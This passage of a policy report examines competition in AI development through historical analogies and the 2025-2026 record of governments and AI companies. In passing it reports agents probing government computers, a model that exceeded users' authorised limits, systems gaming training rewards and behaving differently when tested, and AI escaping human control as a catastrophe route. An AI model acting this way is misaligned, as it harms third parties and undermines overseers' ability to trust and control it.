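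Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists to imagine that they had just completed a very promising project, but that a rival had beaten them with a paper in *Science*. Because this situation is unusual, the last column of the table shows what happened in the most similar cases in the archive.

| | Biologists' average guess | All cases in the archive | Most similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
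| Chance of being beaten before publication | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance that the beaten team still publishes | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Shortfall in citations compared with the winner | 59% | 21% | 14% |

The biologists were too pessimistic on all three questions. Some of the gap in the first row may come from definitions, since a scientist might feel beaten by a related paper that the archive would not match to the same protein. Definitions can't easily explain the other two rows. In the terms of RAND's two-country game, the biologists overestimated A − B, the difference between coming first and coming second, which would make them too willing to race. Learning the true figures might slow them down, as Hill and Stein hope, but the survey did not test this.

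Teams that lost while still working on their structures were better able to change their plans than teams that had already deposited theirs. They took 1.4 years longer to go from X-ray data to publication, and they often added more proteins or studied what the protein does. Some used the winner's structure to help complete their own. Their work still had value after they lost, so they could stop hurrying and aim for a different result.

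### Deadlines for approving drugs

Research on American drug approvals examines a case where hurry affects safety more directly. By 2008 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had promised to decide on 90 percent of new drugs within ten months of an application, or six months for priority drugs. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, no law forced the FDA to meet these deadlines, but average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

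In March 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues published a study of these deadlines in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. As Harvard News Office (2008) reported, they found that the FDA approved many drugs just before the deadline. Companies were more likely to withdraw these drugs later for safety reasons or have to change their labels.

The FDA replied that the data contained mistakes. Carpenter agreed, but said the agency's own records had errors too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected figures for drugs approved between 1993 and 2005. Of the 88 approved close to a deadline, 15 percent were later withdrawn for safety reasons or given the FDA's strongest warning, compared with 5 percent of the other 226.

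The corrections therefore left the main finding intact, but the percentages represent only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a dispute over a few dates could change the conclusion. If reviewers had actually approved four of those 13 drugs well away from a deadline, the rates would be about 11 and 7 percent, and chance could easily explain the difference.

Drugs approved at the deadline might also be riskier even if nobody had rushed, because reviewers may approve easy drugs early and take all the time they have over doubtful ones. A better test would compare drugs approved at the deadline with equally doubtful drugs that reviewers had more time to consider.

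If Carpenter is right, people who must decide by a fixed date let more problems through, which supports the explanation of the 1960 Soviet launch-pad disaster. But no other agency was trying to approve the same drugs before the FDA, so his study cannot show how often races create such deadlines, or whether a government in a race would postpone one for safety.

### Arms races and war

Political scientists have spent decades testing whether arms races lead to war. They usually define an arms race as two states both raising military spending unusually fast over several years. They then check whether disputes in which at least one side threatens or uses force become wars more often between such states than between others.

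In a 1979 study, Michael Wallace examined 99 disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. An arms race had preceded 28 of them, and 23 of those (82 percent) became wars. Of the other 71, three (4 percent) became wars.

Much of this result depended on how Wallace counted. He treated each pair of countries separately, so most of his 26 wars came from the two world wars. He also measured a race by multiplying the two countries' rates of spending growth. If one country raised its spending by 30 percent a year and the other by 3 percent, the pair would score the same as two countries that each raised theirs by about 9.5 percent, though only the second pair looks much like a race.

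In 1983 Paul Diehl found no significant relationship between mutual military build-ups and the escalation of disputes to war. He combined disputes that belonged to the same war and counted a build-up only when both countries raised military spending by at least 8 percent a year for three years. Only a quarter of the disputes that followed such a build-up became wars, and 10 of his 13 wars had no build-up before them. Susan Sample reanalysed the evidence in the late 1990s and concluded that mutual build-ups did make escalation more likely before 1945 but not afterwards, possibly because of nuclear weapons.

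All three considered only countries already in a dispute, so they missed arms races that occurred without one. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison addressed this in 2005 by looking for arms races among long-standing rivals, whether or not a dispute followed. They found that arms races were associated with more disputes and more wars. Most of the evidence therefore suggests some association, though much weaker than Wallace reported.

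The association still doesn't show that arming causes war, because governments arm when they expect to fight. Suppose, as an invented example, that arming has no effect on whether any of 100 disputes ends in war. In 20 of them, the countries have a serious quarrel that makes them 80 percent likely to arm and 50 percent likely to fight. In the other 80, the chances are 10 percent and 5 percent. About 35 percent of the disputes with an arms race would then end in war, compared with about 7 percent of the rest. Arming would seem to make war nearly five times as likely, even though the quarrels caused both the arming and the wars. Researchers can adjust for known quarrels, such as those over territory, but not for everything that leaders privately expected. The bias could also run the other way, if arming deterred some wars.

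Total military spending is also a crude way to detect a race for one technology. A researcher who looked only at defence budgets would have missed Apollo, which was in a civilian agency's budget, and the Manhattan Project, which was a small, secret part of wartime spending.

### How close these outcomes are to safety

The protein studies come closest to the models of a technology race, because they measure how competitors' care changes with the rivalry they expect. But a poor protein structure mainly wastes other scientists' time and money, and they can replace it with a better one. The scientist who rushed also loses something, because the structure is a worse product. A hastily built weapon or AI system might perform very well and still be dangerous, mostly to people outside the project. Its developers might then reduce their care more than the biologists did, unless they expected to be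 among the victims.

Drug withdrawals involve injuries and deaths, so they are closer to safety in the ordinary sense, but they are less like a technology race because the people in a hurry were regulators who had not developed the drugs. Most new strategic technologies have had no independent regulator with the power to refuse approval. Doctors can also stop prescribing a harmful drug, which makes withdrawals a poor guide to irreversible accidents.

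Of the three outcomes, only war is comparable in scale to the disasters people fear from AGI. But war results from leaders' decisions to fight, and can happen even if every weapon works as its designers intended. Statistics on arms races are therefore relevant to the danger of war between rivals, but are almost no evidence of whether engineers in a race will lose control of what they build.

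## The record of governments and AI companies in 2025 and 2026

What governments and frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time) did in 2025 and 2026 is evidence about competition in AI itself, unlike studies of protein research, drug approvals and arms races. But this evidence covers a short period, and much of it comes from the competitors.

### How far Washington leads

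In his first order on AI, in January 2025, President Trump told officials to end his predecessor's measures to regulate advanced models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The White House followed this with an AI Action Plan in July. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the 23-page plan was written by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state.

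The Action Plan said that the United States must win the AI race as it had won the space race. Apollo had a destination, a deadline and money from Congress, whereas the Action Plan set no target for AGI. It left most of the work to companies, once the government had removed regulations and made it easier to build data centres and power stations. In December 2025 Trump extended this approach to state laws. His order (Federal Register, 2025) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" state AI laws and refer some of them to a task force of government lawyers.

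In spring 2026, an American model rather than a Chinese one put the hands-off policy under strain. Anthropic had built Mythos, which was exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software, and withheld it from the public. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that the White House was preparing to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful new models.

Officials disagreed about how far to go. According to the online magazine Tech Policy Press, Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, were among those who saw Mythos as a national security emergency. Sacks and his allies in venture capital saw it as a competitive asset to protect from the government's regulators. Officials rewrote the draft order to forbid mandatory licensing, but Sacks still worried that voluntary reviews would eventually become mandatory. The White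 House put off the order, and Axios' *AI+ Government* judged that the accelerationists had won for now.

Trump issued a version of the order in June. It lets the government review the most advanced models for cybersecurity risks before release, but developers take part voluntarily. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes the order as an attempt to exercise oversight without abandoning the administration's opposition to regulation.

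Another edition of Axios' *AI+ Government* listed new deadlines for the national security agencies. They had until October to set up a partnership with frontier developers to share intelligence about threats, test models by attacking them, and help secure advanced systems. They also had 120 days to revise their purchasing rules so they could quickly adopt the best models from several suppliers. Here the government is a customer that wants a choice of suppliers, whereas during the Manhattan Project it owned the plants and everything they made.

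### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. They agreed to internal checks, risk assessments and outside reviews of their models. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* notes that the accord is voluntary and seems to have no legal force. It adds that Trump had ruled out federal regulation, although some industry leaders had recently asked for it.

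Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it reports to Trump and Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its first task is to keep the United States in the lead. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* quotes Clayton as saying in an interview, "The risk of not being first is high."

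The Force is a committee with no announced budget for building AI. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that it will not operate as a research laboratory. Officials said it would leave most risk management to the industry and try to avoid both excessive regulation and rules that entrench particular companies (Tothemaonline's *Ο Τραμπ διόρισε τον Τζέι Κλέιτον «τσάρο» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης στις ΗΠΑ*, in Greek).

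The Force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It also told AI companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate a failure to take responsibility (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The warning sounds firmer than the Force's powers, since the charter covers how the government could respond better under existing laws. The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role. The deadline is 1 February 2027 if counted from Trump's announcement, or about 12 February if counted from the charter's adoption.

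| Step | Stated aim | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Win the AI race, mainly by removing obstacles | None |
| Order on model reviews, June 2026 | Find cybersecurity risks before release | Voluntary review |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal checks and outside reviews | Voluntary pledge |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Keep the American lead and assess risks | No new powers announced |

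The Justice Department announced a task force on 5 November. Its lawyers will coordinate prosecutions and try to stop foreign states and criminals from misusing American AI, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The task force protects American AI companies' lead without directing their research.

The American government pays for only a small part of frontier AI development, even including the Genesis Mission, and it doesn't direct the companies' research. But it tries to keep them ahead by removing rules, challenging state laws and limiting the chips that China can buy. The contest is therefore state-led only in the weakest sense, and the companies would probably continue it if the government lost interest, because they have their own customers and investors.

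Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the policy in similar terms. In *Import AI 473*, Clark (2026) reviewed a RAND paper on possible American strategies and judged current policy closest to "acceleration", in which a government relies on markets and competition to produce safety as a by-product. He compared this to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes. Clark is not a neutral judge, because his company wants more public oversight. He also wrote before the accord and the Force, but neither lets the government slow AI development without the companies' consent.

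The events of 2026 also show that a government's interest can change quickly once a model looks dangerous. Within about sixteen months of Trump's first order, officials who had promised to leave developers alone were arguing about compulsory licences. This makes a late takeover of AGI development more plausible than the Action Plan alone would suggest, but it leaves open whether such a government would want to speed up the work or control it. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reported that the Force still had to reconcile fiercely divided factions in the Cabinet.

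### Does China have a national drive to AGI?

The Chinese government wanted to lead the world in AI before most American politicians were worried about it. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, called for attention to the development of "general artificial intelligence" and to its risks. The Chinese phrase, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, such as an ordinary chatbot that handles many kinds of question, so the statement may not have been an endorsement of AGI.

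Some Chinese companies are more explicit about pursuing AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said that AGI is his company's goal. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, called AGI a starting point on the way to superintelligence. Earlier that year Alibaba had promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on computing and AI infrastructure over three years.

China's official AI targets are mostly about using the technology. In August 2025 the State Council launched an "AI Plus" programme that called for AI agents and devices to reach more than 70 percent of their potential users by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The programme covers factories, schools, hospitals and government offices. In April 2025 Xi Jinping had told the Politburo that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications, and that China should build its own chips and basic software.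 A government in a hurry to reach AGI might want all this, but so would one that only wanted a more productive economy.

China's largest state commitment relevant to AGI is a fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), set up in 2024 to invest in semiconductors. Chips are useful for AGI, but also for phones, cars and missiles. Provincial governments and state banks spend on AI as well, and outsiders cannot easily add up the total or work out how much of it supports the most advanced models.

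Specialists disagree about how seriously China is pursuing AGI. William Hannas and colleagues, in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025), take its interest seriously and point to state-supported research on routes other than large language models, including AI modelled on the brain or trained in robots. If they are right, an observer who counts only those models and the data centres that train them could underestimate the effort. The Commission that recommended a Manhattan Project-like program in 2024 also thought the danger of a Chinese lead was real.

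Rendall and colleagues think it is far from clear that the United States and China are racing. They see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they observe that China's public statements and actions don't suggest it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a specialist in AI governance, who concludes that people associated with the United States have constructed and promoted almost all of the race narrative. Technology companies do much of the lobbying, and they gain if officials believe there is a race, much as the Air Force gained from high estimates of Soviet missiles.

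The public record may be incomplete, since the Manhattan Project and Biopreparat were both secret. A crash programme for AGI would probably be harder to hide if it needed enormous numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity. The CIA's missile analysts reasoned similarly about Soviet construction work in the late 1950s, but they did not trust the conclusion.

Chip limits make the Chinese case harder to interpret. Liang said in 2024 that his company's problem was the American ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Chinese developers could therefore be using less computing power than their American rivals because they cannot get more, regardless of what they or their government want. Amazon alone expects to spend about twelve times as much in 2026 as Alibaba's plan implied for an average year, but that gap is evidence of resources and only indirectly of intentions.

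American policy has also been inconsistent. Rendall and colleagues point out that the government repeatedly loosened its controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government sure it was racing for superintelligence would have had little reason to do that.

The evidence suggests that China is pushing for strong AI companies, wide use of AI and independence in chips. Several of those companies want to build AGI, and the state helps them. There is no good public evidence of a single national programme to reach AGI first. In this respect, China is more like the United States than American descriptions of the race imply, though its government could direct its companies more easily if it decided to.

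### The US–China dialogue

In September 2026 the US and China began to discuss AI in their trade talks, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). When Xi visited Washington later that month, he and Trump agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, as described in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). A few days after the summit, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI.

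Bessent explained the purpose of the dialogue on 10 November. He expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted to prevent misunderstandings while the two countries went on competing.

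On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen, the United States announced new restrictions on AI chips that reached data centres in third countries. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the restrictions among the main threats to the improvement in US-China relations.

Trump and Xi's meeting on 19 November lasted an hour and was friendly, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. China said the two countries would cooperate more on AI, but neither side announced a breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects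 Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. They expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

An alert channel is easy to accept because it needs no inspectors and leaves neither side weaker. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their capitals in June 1963 for similar reasons, and both continued to build missiles afterward. Such a channel could stop an accident from turning into a confrontation, but it cannot reassure either government about how fast the other is moving. In the repeated version of RAND's game, a pact needs that reassurance to hold. Exchanging test methods might do a little more, since officials could better interpret the other side's statements about its models if they knew how it measured danger.

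### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Companies' published safety policies are some of the most direct evidence about whether competition makes them less careful. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in September 2023, committed the company to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. The October 2024 version added an exception in a footnote. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer was about to cross one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's contribution to the total risk would then be small. The company promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the danger openly and press the government to regulate.

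Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and relied on published safety plans and regular risk reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

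Other leading developers had already made their precautions conditional on what their rivals did. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it must first confirm that the risks have changed and say publicly what it is doing. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

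The reasoning in Anthropic's footnote resembles RAND's two-country game, and both are less persuasive if most of the danger comes from whoever finishes first. The 2026 condition is more like Armstrong's result that a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows.

In these documents, the people in charge wrote that a rival's conduct could lead them to lower their own precautions, which is evidence that most of the accident inquiries lacked. But these rules cover situations that might arise, and a company can have an escape clause without using it. A company can also give up a promise without skipping a test. Rivals may also not be the only reason to promise less. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine a large developer that fails to follow its own published safety framework, which makes ambitious promises riskier even for a company with no close competitor.

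The evidence about testing shows more directly what companies did, but it is harder to verify. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that some staff and outside testers had only days to examine new models. Testers had about six months for GPT-4, and one of them said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. The newspaper relied on eight people who knew the process and linked the shorter testing time to pressure to stay ahead of competitors.

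OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. That could be true. The structural biologists with less reason to race also finished sooner, and their work on important proteins was no worse. Judging OpenAI's claim requires knowing which dangers the shorter tests missed, and the company has the best information about that.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 several AI companies stopped work while their rivals continued, so competition does not simply drive companies to take ever less care.

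| Company and date | What it stopped or held back | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, spring | Public release of Mythos | The model's ability to find security flaws |
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models for two weeks; its largest planned training run until 28 August | A security incident involving its agents |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests, and riskier training tasks for several weeks | Security incidents during tests |
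| OpenAI, late September | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Further incidents involving its agents |
| OpenAI, late September | Planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests |

*Path to Astra* (2026) describes the measures OpenAI took in August. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, for models it meant to release. Anthropic described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Associated Press article *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that OpenAI said in September it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did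 not reliably stay within the limits its users had authorised.

These were real sacrifices in a business where a few weeks can matter, but the companies chose what to stop and what to continue. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, about three weeks after announcing its own measures. NASA flew no astronauts for more than twenty months after the Apollo 1 fire. A software company can change its product much faster than NASA could rebuild a spacecraft, so the shorter delays don't prove that the AI companies were less careful.

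Pauses are also hard to check from outside. OpenAI decided what counted as a pause, when it started and when it could safely end. Outsiders can see release dates and announcements but not training runs. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the July incident that preceded OpenAI's first pause, but it studied the agents' behaviour, not how much the company slowed down.

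Rivals did not visibly stop at the same time. xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, and DeepSeek released a test version of a new model on 21 August. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, days after OpenAI's second pause, though it restricted access at first. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Companies finish most of the work on a model well before launch, so a slowdown in training during August might not show up in releases for months.

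### Why the companies paused

The timing suggests that the pauses were mainly a response to the incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work within weeks of discovering that their systems had misbehaved, and they mostly stopped the kinds of work involved. NASA responded similarly to the Apollo 1 fire in 1967. Responding to an incident is different from slowing down because of a danger that nobody has yet seen, so the pauses are weak evidence of how a company would treat a risk whose first sign was a catastrophe.

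Legal pressure may have contributed. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* that the Federal Trade Commission began investigating AI companies before OpenAI disclosed its role in the July incident. A company whose agents break into someone else's computers also has to worry about lawsuits and prosecution. The White House is a less likely cause, because Trump was publicly rejecting a slowdown in September and the Super Intelligence Force did not exist until October.

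Reputation as an explanation is difficult to separate from law and from the incidents themselves. The victim of the July attack had made it public before OpenAI found that its own agents were likely responsible, so the company could not have kept the matter quiet and had good reason to be seen to act. Reputation explains the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra less well, because the model's problems appeared in internal tests before the public could have been harmed, and the public learned of the decision from a newspaper report.

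That decision may also have made commercial sense. OpenAI had begun selling GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so it could hold back the successor without leaving customers with an old product. A model that exceeds its authorisation is also a bad product, especially for a business that wants to give it access to money or private files. Safety and commercial interest both favoured caution here, whereas most race models assume that caution only slows a competitor down.

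The pauses therefore count against the simplest version of the race to the bottom, in which competitors take no care at all, but not against the formal models, most of which predict only that competitors will take less care. Nobody can test that prediction, because doing so would require knowing whether OpenAI would have paused for longer, or tested its agents more thoroughly in the first place, if no other company had been close behind it.

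### Calls for everyone to slow down

The companies' leaders say that competition makes restraint harder. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the aim and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote that Amodei was right, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

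NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Employees who leave may be more worried than those who stay, so resignations like his are poor evidence of what most staff believe. They do show that some people inside the companies shared outside critics' concern about speed.

The executives' statements fit RAND's coordination game, in which each side would rather be careful if the other is. They also fit a prisoner's dilemma, because a company that intends to race still gains by persuading its rivals to slow down. Leading companies may also want strict rules because these can be easier for them to meet than for smaller competitors. We can distinguish these explanations by looking at what the companies give up. Anthropic and OpenAI accepted some scrutiny by agreeing to admit evaluators, but neither promised to train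 or release models more slowly if the other did the same.

AI companies might have trouble promising each other on their own to hold back products, because competition law restricts such agreements between rivals. On 9 September, OpenAI asked for mandatory national regulation, which would avoid that problem by binding everyone, but Trump rejected it. The evaluators could still be useful if they can see internal schedules and speak freely about them. They could record when a company shortens a test and whether a competitor's launch was the reason, while the people who made the decision are still there to answer questions.

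## Arguments over whether the comparison carries over to AI

Companies are leading the development of AI, whereas governments led the projects to build the atomic bomb and land people on the Moon. AGI differs from those two projects in other ways, and each difference makes some of the historical lessons less applicable without affecting others.

### Eight features compared

"Weights" in the table are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model.

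| Feature | Atomic bomb | Apollo | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A nuclear explosion | A landing and safe return by 1970 | Disputed |
| Owner | Government | Government, with contractors | Competing companies |
| Secrecy | Very high | Low | Products are public; leading companies guard their best weights and methods |
| Civilian use | None for the weapon itself | Little | Most of today's use |
| Copying | Four years, with stolen designs | The Soviet Union tried and failed | A thief can copy the weights as a file |
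| Visibility to rivals | Huge plants, known to Soviet spies | Public launches | Visible data centres, hidden software |
| Finish | Test of July 1945 | Landing of July 1969 | None agreed |
| Control of the finished product | Stays with its owner | Stays with its owner | Uncertain |

A government can rush toward a goal it has not clearly defined. Roosevelt approved a larger bomb programme after the MAUD report made a bomb look affordable, and officials could decide that AGI is affordable without agreeing on what it is. Planning would be harder, as it was for DARPA in the 1980s when it tried to set dates for future inventions.

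The lack of a finish line affects when a race to AGI would stop. The Moon race ended soon after the landing, but the nuclear race went on to hydrogen bombs and missiles. AGI looks more like the nuclear case, since its owner could use it to build something better. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think only a decisive strategic advantage could serve as a finish line. Without one, countries would simply be competing, as they do over economic growth.

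Congress ended the supersonic airliner by refusing to fund it, but it cannot end AI development that way because private companies own it. The missile gap's lesson about self-interest still applies, though, because AI companies can also gain from alarm about a rival.

Civilian use of AI makes the Baruch Plan's main difficulty worse. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that military and civilian AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for example with special hardware or watermarks. This could help governments distinguish military systems from civilian ones, but it wouldn't show how close a rival was to AGI.

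An AI model is much easier to copy than the atomic bomb was. Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a bomb design, but it still had to build reactors and make plutonium. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and needs only the chips to run it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that experts generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, where the top level would stop the best-funded state attackers. Rivals can also train their own models on a leading model's answers. The lesson about secrecy therefore carries over to AI. Secrecy at Los Alamos kept out independent reviewers who could have checked the calculation of whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but it didn't stop Fuchs from passing on the design.

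The missile gap is an even stronger warning for AI, because a rival's progress is harder to check. Satellites eventually let American analysts count Soviet launchers. They can also find a data centre, but they can't show what its computers are doing.

The last feature has no real precedent, since a bomb doesn't resist being dismantled. Rendall and colleagues point to current AI systems that knowingly break rules to earn rewards in training, and to others that can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently when they are. The lesson that carries over best is from the question of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. If a mistake would be irreversible, people without a stake in the project should check the danger beforehand.

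### Is a state project coming?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a state project was likely in *Situational Awareness*, an influential essay series from June 2024. He predicted that far more spending and better methods would soon produce AI that could do any cognitive job, and that the US government would take over once officials grasped its military value. He expected a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site between late 2026 and 2028. He also recommended that the United States compete fiercely to stay ahead, because he thought the survival of the free world was at stake. No such takeover has happened yet, but most of his forecast period is still to come.

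One objection is that the reasoning used to predict a state-led AGI project would also have predicted a Manhattan Project for electricity. Electricity spread quickly, and every tank factory needed it, yet private companies developed most of it and armies bought it like everyone else. Governments usually keep only the last few steps of making a weapon secret. A rival with plenty of electricity still can't build a B-2 bomber without the blueprints and the engineers. If AGI is a similar input, no government would need to monopolise it, because armed forces could buy general models from companies and protect only their own data, tools and plans.

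The disagreement is mainly about how much work it takes to turn a general model into a military advantage. James Fearon, a political scientist who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, gives the objection some support by pointing out that even a brilliant plan for drone swarms would require factories, training and thousands of small decisions by people who want different things. But if an AI could do much of this planning itself, the army would have less left to do. Cyberattacks need no factories, which is why Anthropic's Mythos alarmed some officials in 2026.

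AGI also has a bottleneck that electricity lacked, the huge number of advanced chips needed to train a leading model. That could let a government take control without nationalising a company. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act allows the president to make companies accept defence contracts and to control the distribution of scarce materials. A president might use it to reserve so much computing power that private developers could no longer train their largest models, though people dispute whether this would work without Congress or the courts.

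A government takeover could also come too late. Officials may act only when a system frightens them, and by then other developers may be less than a year from matching it.

The electricity argument is a good reason to doubt that a government takeover is inevitable. It is a weaker reason to doubt more limited government control, such as reserving chips, guarding weights or deciding who may use the most dangerous models.

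### Kreps's case for speed

Sarah Kreps supports faster development for a different reason from Aschenbrenner's. In her chapter of the collection, she argues that states get into crises because they misjudge each other's abilities, intentions and limits, as the United States and the Soviet Union repeatedly did between 1945 and 1962. A faster race would shorten the uncertain years before AGI. AGI might then help by simulating how a blockade or sanctions would affect a rival, and governments whose forecasts agreed would be less likely to surprise each other.

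Two assumptions limit Kreps's argument. She expects full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, which leaves a long uncertain period to shorten. If AGI is only a few years away, as Miles Brundage and many others believe, hurrying would remove much less uncertainty. She also assumes that governments and companies can tell roughly how fast their rivals are progressing from published tests and how much computing power they use. Kreps admits that a country that is open about its progress could lose out to one that isn't, and a race would make countries more afraid of this.

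The missile gap supports her diagnosis more than her remedy. Better photographs exposed the error in 1961, while both countries were still building missiles. Governments could likewise try to see each other's AI programs more clearly without speeding up their own.

### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin by granting much of what advocates of racing believe, including that AGI is feasible soon and would bring a decisive strategic advantage. They still think racing is against a country's own interests. They list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe:

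- AI systems escape human control
- someone uses obedient AI to seize power
- a country starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI
- a series of disruptions wears society down until it collapses
- people gradually hand over so many decisions that they lose control without any single failure

Making AI reliably obedient would solve only the first of these problems. The others also require laws, treaties and public debate, which take time and are hard to conduct in secret. Racing would also undermine safety research, much of which consists of tests for dangerous behaviour. These tests are of little use if a developer won't stop when a model fails them, for fear of falling behind.

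The usual reply is that safety research needs more capable models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that technical work may need them, but find it much less plausible that work on treaties and legislation does.

Rendall and colleagues group the dangers of a race into three: a rival may win, the race may cause a war, or people may lose control of AI. Americans who favour racing could lose the race, but a country that holds back could lose too. The first danger is therefore a reason not to race only if restraint makes the rival less likely to race.

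Opinion on the third danger is divided. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40 percent thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence that year, found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI is a large threat to human survival or that it is no threat. Rendall and colleagues argue that people should take the risk of extinction seriously even if it is unlikely. They are right, but their argument doesn't settle the matter for someone who thinks that a rival's victory would bring permanent tyranny and that such tyranny is much more likely than extinction.

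*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the race to build superintelligence is self-defeating. The more power superintelligence would give its owner, the more reason a rival has to attack before it is built, and the more easily the winner's own leaders could use it against their citizens. The best reply to the first point is that the rival may not attack. Rendall and colleagues, who share many of these worries, admit that governments might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction or be unwilling to bomb a nuclear-armed country. Even if no rival attacked, the danger from the winner's own leaders would remain.

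### Would AGI defeat nuclear deterrence?

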